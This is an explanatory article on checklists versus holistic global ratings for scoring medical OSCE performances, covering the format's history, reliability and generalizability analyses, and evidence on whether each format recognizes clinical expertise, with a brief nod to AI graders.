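# Itemized checklists versus holistic global ratings in assessing performance

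## What do a checklist and a global rating ask of an examiner?

An examiner watching a practical task can mark it in two main ways. With a *checklist*, the examiner marks each item on a list of specific actions or features, usually as done or not done. With a *global rating*, the examiner judges the whole performance, or a few broad aspects of it, on a graded scale. Medical educators have compared the two since the 1980s, mostly in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates rotate through short simulated clinical tasks and an examiner marks each one. Builders of AI graders now face the same choice, since a large language model can mark another model's answer against a list of separate criteria or give it a single overall verdict.

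### The OSCE and the examinations before it

The long case and the unstructured oral examination, or viva, were mainstays of clinical assessment for much of the twentieth century, according to Rangiah (2026) in *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*. *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013), the first part of a two-part guide for medical schools, explains how they worked. In a long case, the candidate spent 30 to 45 minutes taking a history from one real patient and examining them, often unobserved, and then answered whatever questions the examiners chose. In a viva, two examiners questioned the candidate for 10 to 15 minutes about a case transcript, a specimen or test results. Many schools added short cases, in which the candidate briefly examined five or six patients in front of two examiners.

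The long case had one strength, which its defenders still cite, in that it closely resembled a doctor's ordinary work. But candidates saw different patients, and examiners had no common set of questions or mark sheet, so a candidate's result could depend on which patient and examiners they got. Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, reports that the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States dropped its oral clinical examination after finding that examiners' marks correlated poorly with one another.

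In 1975 Ronald Harden, who had recently moved from Glasgow to the University of Dundee, and several colleagues published an alternative in which every candidate would go round the same circuit of short tasks and examiners would use marking sheets they had agreed in advance. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, describes arriving in Dundee in 1975 with memories of the "steeplechase", a histology test in which students at the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland moved along a row of microscopes with an answer sheet. Gleeson titled a 1977 diploma dissertation "objective structured clinical examination", and shortened the title to an acronym because it was too long to repeat in a questionnaire. Dundee used the format in its final surgery examination in June 1977, when over 100 students passed through 20 stations in one morning. Harden and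 Gleeson put the name into print in January 1979.

The 2013 guide instead dates Harden's first OSCE, in Dundee, to 1972. Gleeson, who took part in the events and has the memos, says published histories of the OSCE contain significant errors. The disagreement may be partly about the name, since Harden's group ran "structured" examinations for some time before anyone called them OSCEs.

The layout has changed little since 1979, when Harden described a circuit of 18 test stations and two rest stations. Students spent four and a half minutes at each and had 30 seconds to change over, so the circuit took 100 minutes. A *station* is one timed task, such as taking a history or listening to a heart, and today it usually lasts 5 to 10 minutes. Many stations use a *standardized patient*, a person trained to play the same role in the same way for every candidate. An examiner watches and fills in the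 score sheet, although at some schools the standardized patient does the marking.

Newble points out that an OSCE is a way of organizing an examination, not a test method like an essay or a multiple-choice question. The circuit fixes the tasks and the timing but not the method of marking. This is one reason why so much of the research on checklists and global ratings comes from OSCEs. A school can keep the candidates, the patient and the task the same and change only the examiner's marking sheet.

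### From ticks to a single grade

The simplest scoring sheet is the binary checklist. Khan, Gaunt and colleagues (2013), in *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, the second part of the same guide, describe it as a list of expected actions, prepared before the examination, which the examiner marks as performed or not performed regardless of how well the candidate did them. The examiner's job is to notice and record, since whoever wrote the list has already decided what matters. One examiner told Gleeson that this amounted to "intellectual boredom".

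To give a single global rating, the examiner instead watches the whole encounter, decides what mattered in this particular performance and picks a point on a scale. The scale can have just three points. When Newble's examiners helped to set a pass mark, they sorted each student into pass, borderline or fail.

Several formats lie between these two:

- A checklist can carry a scale of five to seven points on every line, so that the examiner records how well the candidate did each thing.
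- A station writer can group related actions under one heading, such as the management of the patient's drugs, and ask for a rating of the group.
- A *domain-based rating* drops the individual actions and asks for a handful of grades on broad aspects of the performance.

In *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023), 71 final-year students at a teaching hospital in Riyadh each went through three ten-minute stations in family medicine. One physician at each station scored the same performance on both a 30-mark checklist and a 20-mark sheet covering four domains: clinical competence, communication skills, knowledge and empathy. Mahmoud told the physicians to add up the checklist only after they had entered the domain grades, so that the total would be less likely to influence the grades.

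Authors disagree about where along this range a list stops being a checklist. Khan and colleagues count a list with a rating scale on every line as a checklist, though they also describe each line as a kind of mini global rating. Harden's group began with plain yes-or-no lists, but by 1975 it was also using sheets that mixed the formats. On one, for a heart examination station, the examiner marked twelve steps as satisfactory, attempted but unsatisfactory, or not attempted, and then graded the student's general proficiency on a five-point scale. So when a study reports that "the checklist" or "the global rating" did better, it's worth checking what was on the sheet.

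### Three separate choices

Part of the confusion comes from treating the format as one decision. Someone who designs a score sheet makes at least three.

An examiner may judge whether an action happened, how well the candidate did it, or its result, such as whether the candidate reached the right diagnosis. Newble preferred checklists for specific content that a candidate must demonstrate and global ratings for process, such as the candidate's general approach or skill in explaining things to a patient.

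How much an examiner has to decide also depends on how precisely the standard is written. A checklist could include "takes an adequate pain history" or "asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw", but the first, vaguer line leaves the examiner nearly as much to decide as a rating would. Conversely, a rating can come with a detailed description of each grade. Mahmoud wrote a guide to standardize the marking and used it to train the examiners on practice scenarios before the examination.

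The remaining choice is *aggregation*, the rule that turns separate marks into one score or decision. Under additive scoring, the school sums the items, so points on one item can make up for missing another. Under conjunctive scoring, the candidate must meet certain items, and points elsewhere can't make up for a miss. A single global rating has no written aggregation rule because the examiner combines everything mentally. Domain-based ratings usually have one. For example, Mahmoud's four grades were added into a total, so a student could make up for poor empathy with good knowledge.

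Checklists tend to combine all three settings (observable actions, exact wording and a sum), and people then blame or praise "the checklist" for the effect of only one. For example, Newble attributes *trivialization*, the best-known complaint about checklists, partly to station writers who include only what is easy to define and leave out equally important things that are harder to define. That is a fault in what the examiner judges. Newble also attributes it to marking schemes without appropriate weights, which is a fault in aggregation and needs a separate remedy.

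### An illustration: the chest-pain station

Newble uses chest pain to show how one clinical problem can involve several tasks that an OSCE could test, including taking a history and performing and interpreting an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that can reveal a heart attack in progress. The station and candidates described below are hypothetical. A standardized patient in late middle age reports an hour of chest pain. The examiner has a ten-item checklist, with one point for each item. If the candidate asks for an ECG, the examiner hands over a printed trace that shows a heart attack.

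| Action | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces self and confirms the patient's name | ✓ | ✓ |
| Asks where the pain is and whether it spreads | ✓ | ✓ |
| Asks when the pain began | ✓ | ✓ |
| Asks what makes it better or worse | ✓ | – |
| Asks about breathlessness, sweating and nausea | ✓ | ✓ |
| Asks about earlier heart disease | ✓ | – |
| Asks about smoking and family history | ✓ | – |
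| Asks about medicines and allergies | ✓ | – |
| Takes pulse and blood pressure | ✓ | ✓ |
| Requests an ECG | – | ✓ |
| **Total** | **9** | **6** |

The checklist has no item for the diagnosis. Candidate A is courteous and thorough but never asks for the ECG and finishes without a diagnosis. Candidate B asks fewer questions but asks for the ECG, reads it correctly and tells the examiner that the patient is having a heart attack.

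A checklist records $x_i = 1$ if the candidate did item $i$ and $x_i = 0$ if not, and the additive score is $\sum_i x_i$. One simple way to make the ECG essential is to multiply that sum by $x_{\text{ECG}}$, so that a candidate who omits the ECG scores zero for the station. An examiner giving a global rating might use a five-point scale and judge that missing a heart attack outweighs a well-organized patient history.

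| Scoring rule | Candidate A | Candidate B | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten items | 9 | 6 | A |
| Sum, with the ECG essential | 0 × 9 = 0 | 1 × 6 = 6 | B |
| Global rating, 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | B |

The same ticks that put A first under the plain sum put B first under the essential-ECG rule, so this result alone does not show that the global rating is better. The examiner does the same job in both of those rows of the table, and only the way the ticks are combined differs.

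Weights could also put B ahead of A, but they would have to be large. If the ECG is worth $w$ points and everything else is worth one, A still has 9 and B has $5 + w$, so B overtakes A only when $w$ is greater than 4. In whole points, the school would have to value the ECG at least five times as much as any other action on the list. Adding a one-point line for the correct diagnosis would change what the examiner judges, but A would still lead by 9 to 7. Tighter wording could lower B's score. If the last line read "requests an ECG within the first two minutes" and B asked for it in the fourth minute, B would drop to 5.

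The global rating also has a weakness here, because the grades of 2 and 4 are assumed. Unlike the checklist sums, which follow from the ticks, they depend on what this examiner values. Another examiner might mark down a candidate who never asked about allergies or current medicines when the patient was about to receive urgent treatment. An examiner who highly valued a complete history could rank A first.

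Pairs like A and B are also less common than the argument over formats might suggest. In Mahmoud's study, the checklist and domain totals correlated at 0.86, so most students ranked in much the same order on both. The same physician filled in both sheets, which probably raised the correlation.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers who compare the formats mostly study two properties of the marks. One is *reliability*, the extent to which candidates would get the same results if some incidental feature of the examination changed. There are several kinds of reliability because several such features could change.

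*Inter-rater reliability* is how closely different examiners agree on the same performance. If one examiner gives Candidate A a 9 and another gives a 6, inter-rater reliability is poor. Harden's generation worried most about this kind of reliability. A checklist addresses it because two examiners can usually agree on whether a candidate asked for an ECG, even when they disagree about how well the candidate performed.

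Reliability between items, or *internal consistency*, is how far candidates who do well on one item also tend to do well on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the marks on item $i$ across candidates and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total marks. If the items have nothing to do with one another, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the closer alpha gets to 1. Khan and colleagues regard 0.7 to 0.8 as acceptable for an examination with high stakes. More is not always better, though. Mahmoud notes that a value above 0.9 suggests redundant items, and that a low one may only mean that the parts of the examination test different things.

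*Inter-station reliability* is how consistently candidates rank from one station to another. Researchers often measure this with alpha too, using whole stations in place of items, as Mahmoud did. Alpha for the lines of one checklist and alpha for the stations of a whole circuit measure different things, so a reader has to check which one is reported. The distinction matters a good deal in medicine because of *case specificity*, the finding that doing well on one clinical case only weakly predicts how a person does on another. A student who handles chest pain well may do badly with a headache, and no score sheet for the chest-pain station can detect that. Newble writes that checklists did improve agreement between examiners, but that examiner disagreement turned out to be a minor problem next to case specificity.

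*Validity* is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the ability the examiners want to test. Marks can be highly reliable without being valid. Ten examiners could all give Candidate A nine ticks even though a patient with a heart attack would be better off with Candidate B. The first part of the 2013 guide follows a modern view that treats reliability as one kind of evidence for validity. The other evidence concerns whether the content matches what the curriculum needs to assess, whether the examiners record and process the responses accurately, whether the results agree with other tests of the same ability and diverge from tests of different ones, and whether the examination has good consequences, including for what students choose to learn. The checklist in the illustration does poorly on content because it gives no credit for recognizing the heart attack that the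 station is about.

### Objectivity and "objectification"

The "objective" in the examination's name had more than one meaning. Gleeson wanted the word as a move away from the "luck of the draw", and giving every candidate the same circuit largely achieves that. Newble explains it as standardizing both the task and the scoring, with checklists used to standardize the scoring. It was natural to assume that the two belonged together, and that a school made its examination more objective by replacing examiners' opinions with ticks on a checklist.

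Van der Vleuten, Norman and De Graaff (1991), in *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, challenged that assumption by separating two meanings of "objectivity". The first is a goal of measurement, freedom from subjective influences in general. The second is a set of strategies for reducing measurement error, such as replacing an examiner's impression with a detailed list, which they called *objectification*. Their central claim is that the two do not necessarily coincide, so a school can adopt all the strategies and still fall short of the goal.

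The chest-pain station shows how that can happen. Whether a candidate asked for an ECG is largely a matter of fact. But the panel that wrote the checklist relied on opinion when it made the ECG worth one point in ten, the same as asking about smoking, and when it left out the diagnosis. A panel with different opinions would have written a list that put B ahead of A. The checklist leaves less room for the examiner's judgment, but the panel's judgment still affects every score, and in the same way for every candidate. A bad list is therefore hard to detect by comparing examiners, because they will agree with one another while applying it.

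Van der Vleuten and colleagues supported their claim with a review of studies comparing subjective and objectified methods. They concluded that objectified methods do not inherently give more reliable scores and can have unwanted effects, including trivial content and harm to the way students study. They also noted that these methods can take more effort and narrow the range of behaviour an examination covers. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity* (Norman, Van der Vleuten and De Graaff, 1991), discussed validity, efficiency and acceptability.

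The claim about reliability is only that objectification does not guarantee more reliable scores, which is more modest than it sometimes sounds in later arguments against checklists. A handful of comparisons in which global ratings did equally well would be enough to establish it, even if objectification quite often gave more reliable scores. How often each format does better, and on which kind of reliability, has to be measured.

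## Are checklists more reliable than global ratings?

Checklists have at most a small advantage in agreement between examiners, the kind of reliability that most worried Harden's generation. Global ratings tend to do better on other kinds of reliability, though part of this advantage may come from how researchers ran the comparisons. The number of cases each candidate sees usually affects reliability more than the choice between checklists and global ratings.

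### Pooled results from 45 simulation studies

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies, selected from 11,628 potentially relevant articles, that used both formats to measure the same thing in a simulation. The studies included 1,819 trainees, but most were small, with a median of 27 trainees per study. Trainees worked on manikins, models of single body parts, virtual-reality simulators, animals or cadavers. About half the studies concerned surgery, and most of the rest concerned endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia.

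The review counted any form with two or more yes-or-no items as a checklist, and any form with more than two options per item as a global rating scale. The global forms had six items on average and the checklists had 19, so many of the "global ratings" were closer to domain-based ratings than to a single grade. Thirteen studies used the global form from the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), or a lightly edited version, and another 14 based theirs on it.

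| Kind of reliability | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | 0.78 (0.71–0.83; 23 studies) | 0.81 (0.75–0.85; 21 studies) |
| Inter-item | 0.92 (0.84–0.95; 6 studies) | 0.66 (0–0.84; 4 studies) |
| Inter-station | 0.80 (0.73–0.85; 10 studies) | 0.69 (0.56–0.77; 10 studies) |

Checklist and global rating scores correlated at 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.69–0.81; 16 studies), so scores on one accounted for about 58% of the variance in scores on the other.

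The inter-rater gap of 0.03 is too small to support much of a conclusion. Still, the checklist figure of 0.81 contradicts earlier critics, who wrote that checklists gave an illusion of objectivity with very little reliability. The inter-item gap is the widest in the table but has the weakest support, because the checklist estimate comes from four studies and its interval extends to zero. The inter-station comparison has stronger support, with ten studies on each side, although the intervals overlap there too.

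Results also varied a good deal between studies. For inter-rater reliability, Ilgen and colleagues estimated that real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for 78% of this variation for global ratings and 74% for checklists. The pooled figures are averages over quite different examinations, so a school shouldn't expect an inter-rater reliability of 0.81 just because it has adopted a checklist.

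### Why the two formats come out ahead on different measures

Examiners can differ more when giving a global rating than when ticking a checklist, because to agree on a rating they must also weigh what they saw in much the same way. In these 45 studies, this made little difference to agreement. Most of the examiners were physicians, who may have shared a view of what a good performance looks like. Agreement was high even though fewer than half the studies described any training in how to use the forms.

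Low reliability between items can result from broad coverage, and Ilgen and colleagues noticed that many of the checklists mixed several areas of competence. On a global form, one examiner grades every item, and that examiner's overall impression can raise or lower all the grades together. The pooled inter-item reliability of 0.92 for global ratings is also above the 0.9 at which Mahmoud would suspect redundant items, so it isn't clearly an advantage.

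There are two explanations for the inter-station figures. One is that checklists change from station to station, while nearly all the studies with several stations used one global form throughout. Examiners had more chance to get used to the global form, whereas each checklist had its own content, difficulty and flaws. Ilgen and colleagues suspect that this accounts for at least part of the low checklist figure. In *The assessment of professional competence* (2010), van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues proposed the other explanation, that holistic judgments pick up qualities that a candidate carries from one case to the next. They described the same trade-off as the table, a slight loss of agreement between raters and a larger gain in consistency between stations.

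If the first explanation is right, a school could get much of the benefit by using one common form at every station, whatever its format. If the second is right, the benefit comes from the examiner's judgment. The 45 studies don't show which is right, because the format and the reuse of the form nearly always changed together. Ilgen and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis using only studies with three or more stations, but those studies have the same problem.

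Some evidence also counts against the second explanation. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, found that OSCEs measured interpersonal skills more reliably than clinical skills within a station but less reliably across stations, although interpersonal skill is the sort of broad quality one would expect to carry over. Ilgen and colleagues point out that an earlier review of OSCEs had found a similar inter-station figure for checklists but a lower one for global ratings. So the advantage of global ratings in simulations of technical procedures may shrink or vanish in OSCEs, where schools most often have to choose between the two methods.

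The review has other limits. Nearly all the tasks were technical, and two examiners may find it easier to agree about a row of stitches than about how a doctor breaks bad news. Many studies also deliberately recruited trainees at different stages, which raises reliability without any improvement in the marking. Reliability is the variance due to real differences between candidates divided by the total variance. If the error variance is 4 and candidates in the same year have true scores with a variance of 4, reliability is 4/8, or 0.50. If adding beginners and experts raises the variance of true scores to 16, reliability rises to 16/20, or 0.80, even though the error variance is still 4.

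In 39 of the 45 studies, the same person filled in both forms, often in an unreported order. This is the main limitation of the evidence, because an examiner who has just ticked 17 of 19 boxes is unlikely to give a poor overall grade. That probably raises the correlation between the formats, and it may make global ratings more consistent than they would be without a checklist.

### Examiners who used only one form

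Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, designed their study to avoid that problem. They put 96 medical students at the end of their pre-clinical studies through the same eight stations. Examiners completed detailed checklists for 39 students. For the other 57, they gave a single global rating per station and never saw a checklist. Two independent raters scored a subset of the students. Inter-rater and inter-station reliability were the same for both formats, and scores from both formats correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test the students also took.

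So a global rating can be reliable without a checklist. The study is weaker evidence that the two formats are equally reliable, because with groups of 39 and 57, even a gap as large as that between 0.80 and 0.69 in the inter-station results above would be hard to tell from chance.

A Dutch study of emergency care gave checklists a much worse result. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, studied 144 family-practice residents who had to pass a 15-minute scenario before they could work in an emergency department. One rater watched each resident and completed three forms:

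- a checklist of critical decisions, such as giving oxygen, each marked yes or no for "correct" and again for "timely";
- a nine-item competency scale, with six items on clinical skill and three on communication;
- a single global grade from 1 to 10.

Eight raters then independently scored videos of 22 of the residents. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance in a single rater's scores that comes from differences between residents. It was 0.50 for the global grade, 0.49 for the clinical items, 0.39 for the timing of decisions and 0.30 for their correctness. They estimated that a reliability of 0.80 would require four raters per resident with the global grade, and with the checklist, five for timing and 13 for correctness.

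Dankbaar and colleagues called the checklist the weakest link and concluded that schools should replace checklists in general with more global scales. Their data don't support so broad a conclusion. The lowest agreement in the study, 0.27, was for the three communication items, which were ratings. The checklist was also very easy in the two scenarios that the raters saw on video, where residents had averaged 92% and 96% in the live examination. When nearly everyone scores close to full marks, there is little real difference between candidates, and the intraclass correlation falls even if raters disagree no more than usual. This may also help explain why the checklist correlated with the global grade at 0.19, far below the 0.76 in the review.

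Another reason, according to the raters, was that they disagreed about whether some checklist items were relevant. They included surgeons, anaesthesiologists, internists and emergency physicians. An examiner who thinks an item is pointless may mark it loosely. The simulation studies may have had less of this problem because researchers usually chose raters for their expertise in the procedure being assessed.

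Norman co-wrote both of these studies and the 1991 papers on objectification, so the studies aren't entirely independent of the argument they support. Still, together with the review, they leave little reason to expect a checklist to improve agreement much.

### Case specificity

Each resident in the Dutch study faced only one scenario, and adding raters could not have made up for that. Researchers first noticed case specificity in studies of patient management problems, long written simulations in which a candidate chose each step of a patient's care. They took the choices as a sign of general skill in clinical reasoning, but a good score on one problem hardly predicted a good score on the next, even within the same field. According to van der Vleuten and colleagues' 2010 review, researchers later found the same effect with practically every method of assessment, and it was the main source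 of unreliability in OSCEs.

The finding surprised people who thought of clinical competence as a stable trait like intelligence, but it is less surprising if solving a clinical problem depends heavily on knowing about that problem. A student who has just spent two months on a heart ward will probably do well with chest pain but may never have seen a patient with a thyroid disorder. Dankbaar and colleagues report that correlations between cases rarely exceed the 0.1 to 0.3 range.

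The Spearman-Brown formula shows how quickly extra cases help. If a test has reliability $R$, a test $k$ times as long has a predicted reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}.$$

To derive the formula, let $T$ be the variance of candidates' true scores on one unit of testing and $E$ the variance of the errors, so that $R = T/(T+E)$. Now add up $k$ similar units. A better candidate is ahead by the same amount on each unit, so the true differences grow $k$-fold and their variance becomes $k^2T$. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance grows only to $kE$. The reliability of the total is therefore $k^2T/(k^2T + kE)$, which simplifies to the formula above.

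Suppose the correlation between stations is 0.2, so one station has a reliability of 0.2. Five stations give 0.56, ten give 0.71 and 16 give 0.80. Many schools treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum for an important decision. Reaching it would take only ten stations if the correlation were 0.3, but 36 if it were 0.1.

The same formula can express the difference between formats as a number of stations. If we take the inter-station figures of 0.69 for checklists and 0.80 for global ratings at face value, a checklist examination would need about 1.8 times as many stations to match one with global ratings, or 18 instead of ten. But this estimate rests on the comparison in which the global form stayed the same and the checklists changed, and Cunnington, Neville and Norman found no such advantage when they kept the formats apart. A school can be fairly confident of what it will gain by adding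 good stations, but not of what it will gain by changing the score sheet.

### Testing time and standardization

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, used testing time to compare methods that differ greatly in how tightly they control the task and the marking. Their OSCE had a reliability of 0.54 after one hour. Putting 0.54 into the formula gives

$$R_2 = \frac{2 \times 0.54}{1 + 0.54} \approx 0.70, \qquad R_4 = \frac{4 \times 0.54}{1 + 3 \times 0.54} \approx 0.82, \qquad R_8 = \frac{8 \times 0.54}{1 + 7 \times 0.54} \approx 0.90$$

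for two, four and eight hours. The first extra hour adds 0.16, while the last four hours together add only 0.08. The formula also assumes that the later stations are as good as the earlier ones and that tired examiners and candidates don't start behaving differently.

Several less standardized methods did about as well in the same amount of time:

| Method | Reliability after one hour |
|---|---|
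| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 |
| OSCE | 0.54 |
| Long case with a real patient | 0.60 |
| Standardized patients who visit a doctor's practice undetected | 0.61 |
| Mini-clinical evaluation exercise: an examiner observes a short encounter with a real patient and then asks questions | 0.73 |

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against reading these numbers too strictly, because each comes from a single study and the studies had different designs. The table suggests that a method can be reliable without much structure, and that an hour of OSCE stations is too little for an important decision, but it doesn't show that a long case is more reliable than an OSCE.

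The OSCE replaced long cases and vivas partly because they were unreliable. That unreliability came from how schools used them, since a candidate traditionally had only one long case. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that the OSCE was more reliable mainly because its stations were short, which made room for more cases, and because candidates met a new examiner at each one. In their view, this wider sampling improved reliability far more than standardization did. They add that most methods in ordinary medical training are still unreliable in practice because schools seldom sample enough.

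Average reliability for OSCEs was also below 0.80 in two reviews. Brannick and colleagues pooled 188 alpha values from 39 studies and found an average of 0.66 across stations. *Reliability & Validity of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Al Ghaithi, 2016) reports an average alpha of 0.70 in 49 studies of physicians and residents. In the Brannick review, OSCEs with more stations, or more examiners at each station, were more reliable than average, but the reviewers couldn't explain all the differences in reliability between OSCEs.

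### Dividing the variance among candidates, cases and raters

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach developed to deal with several sources of error at once, makes it possible to compare the value of an extra station with that of an extra examiner. It starts from the total variance in the scores and uses analysis of variance to estimate how much comes from each source. One part, $\sigma^2_p$, reflects lasting differences between candidates, which is what the school wants to measure. Another, $\sigma^2_{pc}$, reflects candidates doing better on some cases than on others, which is case specificity. The rest, $\sigma^2_e$, comes from differences between raters and from whatever the analysis can't explain. (Some cases are also harder than others, but that doesn't affect the ranking when every candidate takes the same ones.) With $n_c$ cases and $n_r$ raters at each, different raters at every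 station, the reliability of the ranking is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pc}}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_c n_r}}.$$

Extra raters shrink only the last term, while extra cases shrink both error terms. Suppose the three parts are 20, 60 and 20. Ten stations with one rater each then give a reliability of 0.71. If the school finds ten more examiners, putting a second one in every station raises reliability to 0.74, while using them to open ten more stations raises it to 0.83. Even a perfect score sheet that removed the last term would raise the reliability of the original ten stations only to 0.77.

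Those numbers are invented, but real examinations show a similar pattern. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) examined the checklist scores of 278 students in Mexico City on an 18-station OSCE. Overall differences between students made up 4.8% of the variance. Another 51% came from students doing better at some stations than at others, together with unexplained error. Each station had only one examiner, so the analysis couldn't separate the examiners' effect from the other sources of variance.

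*Applying generalized theory to optimize the quality of high-stakes objective structured clinical examinations* (2025) describes a resit in Nancy, France, at which 73 students took three stations. Each station had two examiners, and each examiner used both a checklist and a global rating. Differences between examiners accounted for 14.4% of the variance in checklist scores but only 5.1% of the variance in global ratings, the opposite of what someone who adopted checklists to control examiners would expect. However, three stations are very few, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of examiners from that of the circuits they worked on.

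Case specificity, the tendency of students to do better at some stations than others, affected both formats in Nancy. In a second analysis of the same scores, which left examiners out, the variance from this effect was 3.4 times the variance between students overall for checklists and 2.6 times for global ratings. Global ratings had a modest advantage, but a student's result on either form still depended heavily on which cases came up.

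Schools can't add stations indefinitely, because each one needs time, a room and an examiner. They can fit more in by making them shorter, but examiners then have less time to judge each performance. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills and Competencies* cites a surgical examination that needed 38 stations in three hours to reach a reliability above 0.80, which left four and a half minutes for each. It's doubtful that anyone can see much of a surgeon's ability in that time. An alternative was to use eight longer stations over four hours.

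## Which format recognizes expertise?

If a score measures clinical ability, experienced doctors should usually do better on it than students. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) had 14 clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), 14 family-practice residents and 14 family physicians each conduct two 15-minute interviews with standardized patients. The family physicians received the best global ratings of the three groups but the worst checklist scores.

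A checklist that ranks experts below students is a more worrying problem for a school than low reliability. Adding stations can improve reliability, but if they use similar checklists, it will only make the wrong ranking more consistent.

The finding became very influential. According to Wood and Pugh (2019), this one study, which used two psychiatry stations, is the main source of the "doctrine" that checklists miss growing expertise while rating scales detect it.

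### Why experts might lose points

The usual explanation is that experts need fewer steps. Chumley (2008), in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, argues that experienced doctors reach decisions about diagnosis and treatment without doing everything on the list. They then lose points for each skipped step if the list rewards thoroughness. Candidate B in the chest-pain station recognized the heart attack without asking four of the listed questions and lost a point for each.

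Students can earn checklist points without knowing why a question matters. Chumley describes two students who see a patient with a headache. One asks about nausea and changes in vision because something the patient said suggested migraine. The other asks about them as part of a routine used with every patient. Both get the same ticks, although a physician watching could tell they were working at different levels.

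Experts also differ considerably in what they ask. Nendaz, Gut and colleagues (2004), in *Degree of concurrency among experts in data collection and diagnostic hypothesis generation*, had six experienced internists see standardized patients with the same seven complaints. The internists elicited an average of 114 pieces of information per case, but at least five of the six agreed on only 22. If a checklist included everything that any of them had asked, each would lose points for leaving out their colleagues' questions. Chumley thinks panels usually keep only the items that everyone accepts instead. Many of these are general questions, such as when the symptoms started, that a student can ask without knowing anything about the disease.

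There are good reasons to expect experts to lose points, but there is little evidence that they did so by taking shortcuts. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, went back to videotapes of the interviews and classified every utterance as a question, an empathic comment, a summary and so on. All three groups spoke more than once every ten seconds. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the experts'. The groups seemed to have characteristic patterns over time, but only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between them.

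The tapes therefore fit a second explanation at least as well as the first. Experts may have lost points because they spent more of their 15 minutes on things the checklist gave no credit for, such as explaining, responding to the patient's feelings and summing up. If experts skip questions they don't need, the checklist should have fewer items, but if they are doing other useful things, it should have more. Hodges and colleagues favoured giving credit for these other kinds of utterance.

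An older study suggests a milder problem, that checklist scores might stay flat as doctors gain experience. In *Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) observed students from three classes and a group of doctors as they examined simulated patients, and followed another 22 students from before their clinical placements into their first year after graduation. The researchers reviewed the videotapes with participants to reconstruct their reasoning. The quality of participants' diagnoses and management plans was related to their level of education, but most measures of how they worked through a case were not. The only process measure that rose with education was about the content of the diagnoses they were considering. A checklist that covers only how a candidate gathers information may therefore omit most of what improves with training.

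Research on memory offers a shaky parallel. Schmidt and Boshuizen's *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (1993) found that people with intermediate expertise remembered more of a written case than novices or experts did, just as a student might record more details than a senior doctor. The effect disappeared when the researchers restricted study time. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998), a close replication with students and internists, didn't find the effect at all, although diagnostic accuracy rose with expertise as expected.

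### Surgical residents on eight stations

The year before the psychiatry study appeared, some of the same researchers compared the formats in surgery. In *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) tested 53 general surgery residents who were one to six years into their training. Each resident performed simulated operations on bench models at eight 15-minute stations. Two qualified surgeons marked every performance. One completed a checklist written for that operation and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

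| Score | Inter-station reliability |
|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.79 |
| Global rating after a checklist | 0.89 |
| Global rating alone | 0.85 |

By the Spearman-Brown formula, the checklist examination would have needed about 12 stations to match the reliability of 0.85 that the global rating alone reached with eight. Part of this difference may again be due to the checklists changing at every station.

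Regehr and colleagues then used regression to see how well the scores predicted a resident's level of training. The checklist alone explained 58.4% of the variance in training level. Adding the global rating that the same surgeon gave afterwards raised this to 71.1%, so the rating contained information about seniority that the checklist did not. The two surgeons' global ratings together explained 72.5%, which was not significantly more than either rating explained alone.

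Having a checklist did not significantly improve the global rating's reliability or its ability to predict training level. The surgeon who completed both forms could have based the rating on the checklist, but the second surgeon, who had no checklist, gave ratings that were about as reliable and predictive. Regehr and colleagues recommended global ratings for examinations that decide whether a candidate passes, but only when experts give them. Their study provides no evidence about ratings by standardized patients or junior staff.

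The surgical and psychiatric studies, often cited together as evidence against checklists, had quite different results. A checklist that explains more than half the variance in training level recognizes expertise fairly well, even if a rating does better. The surgical checklist probably did this well partly because a surgeon can't skip many steps of an operation. Chumley, who would like schools to abandon or at least rethink OSCE checklists, still considers checklists ideal for tasks with several steps that everyone should do the same way every time, such as starting an intravenous line.

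### Examinations in which checklists kept up

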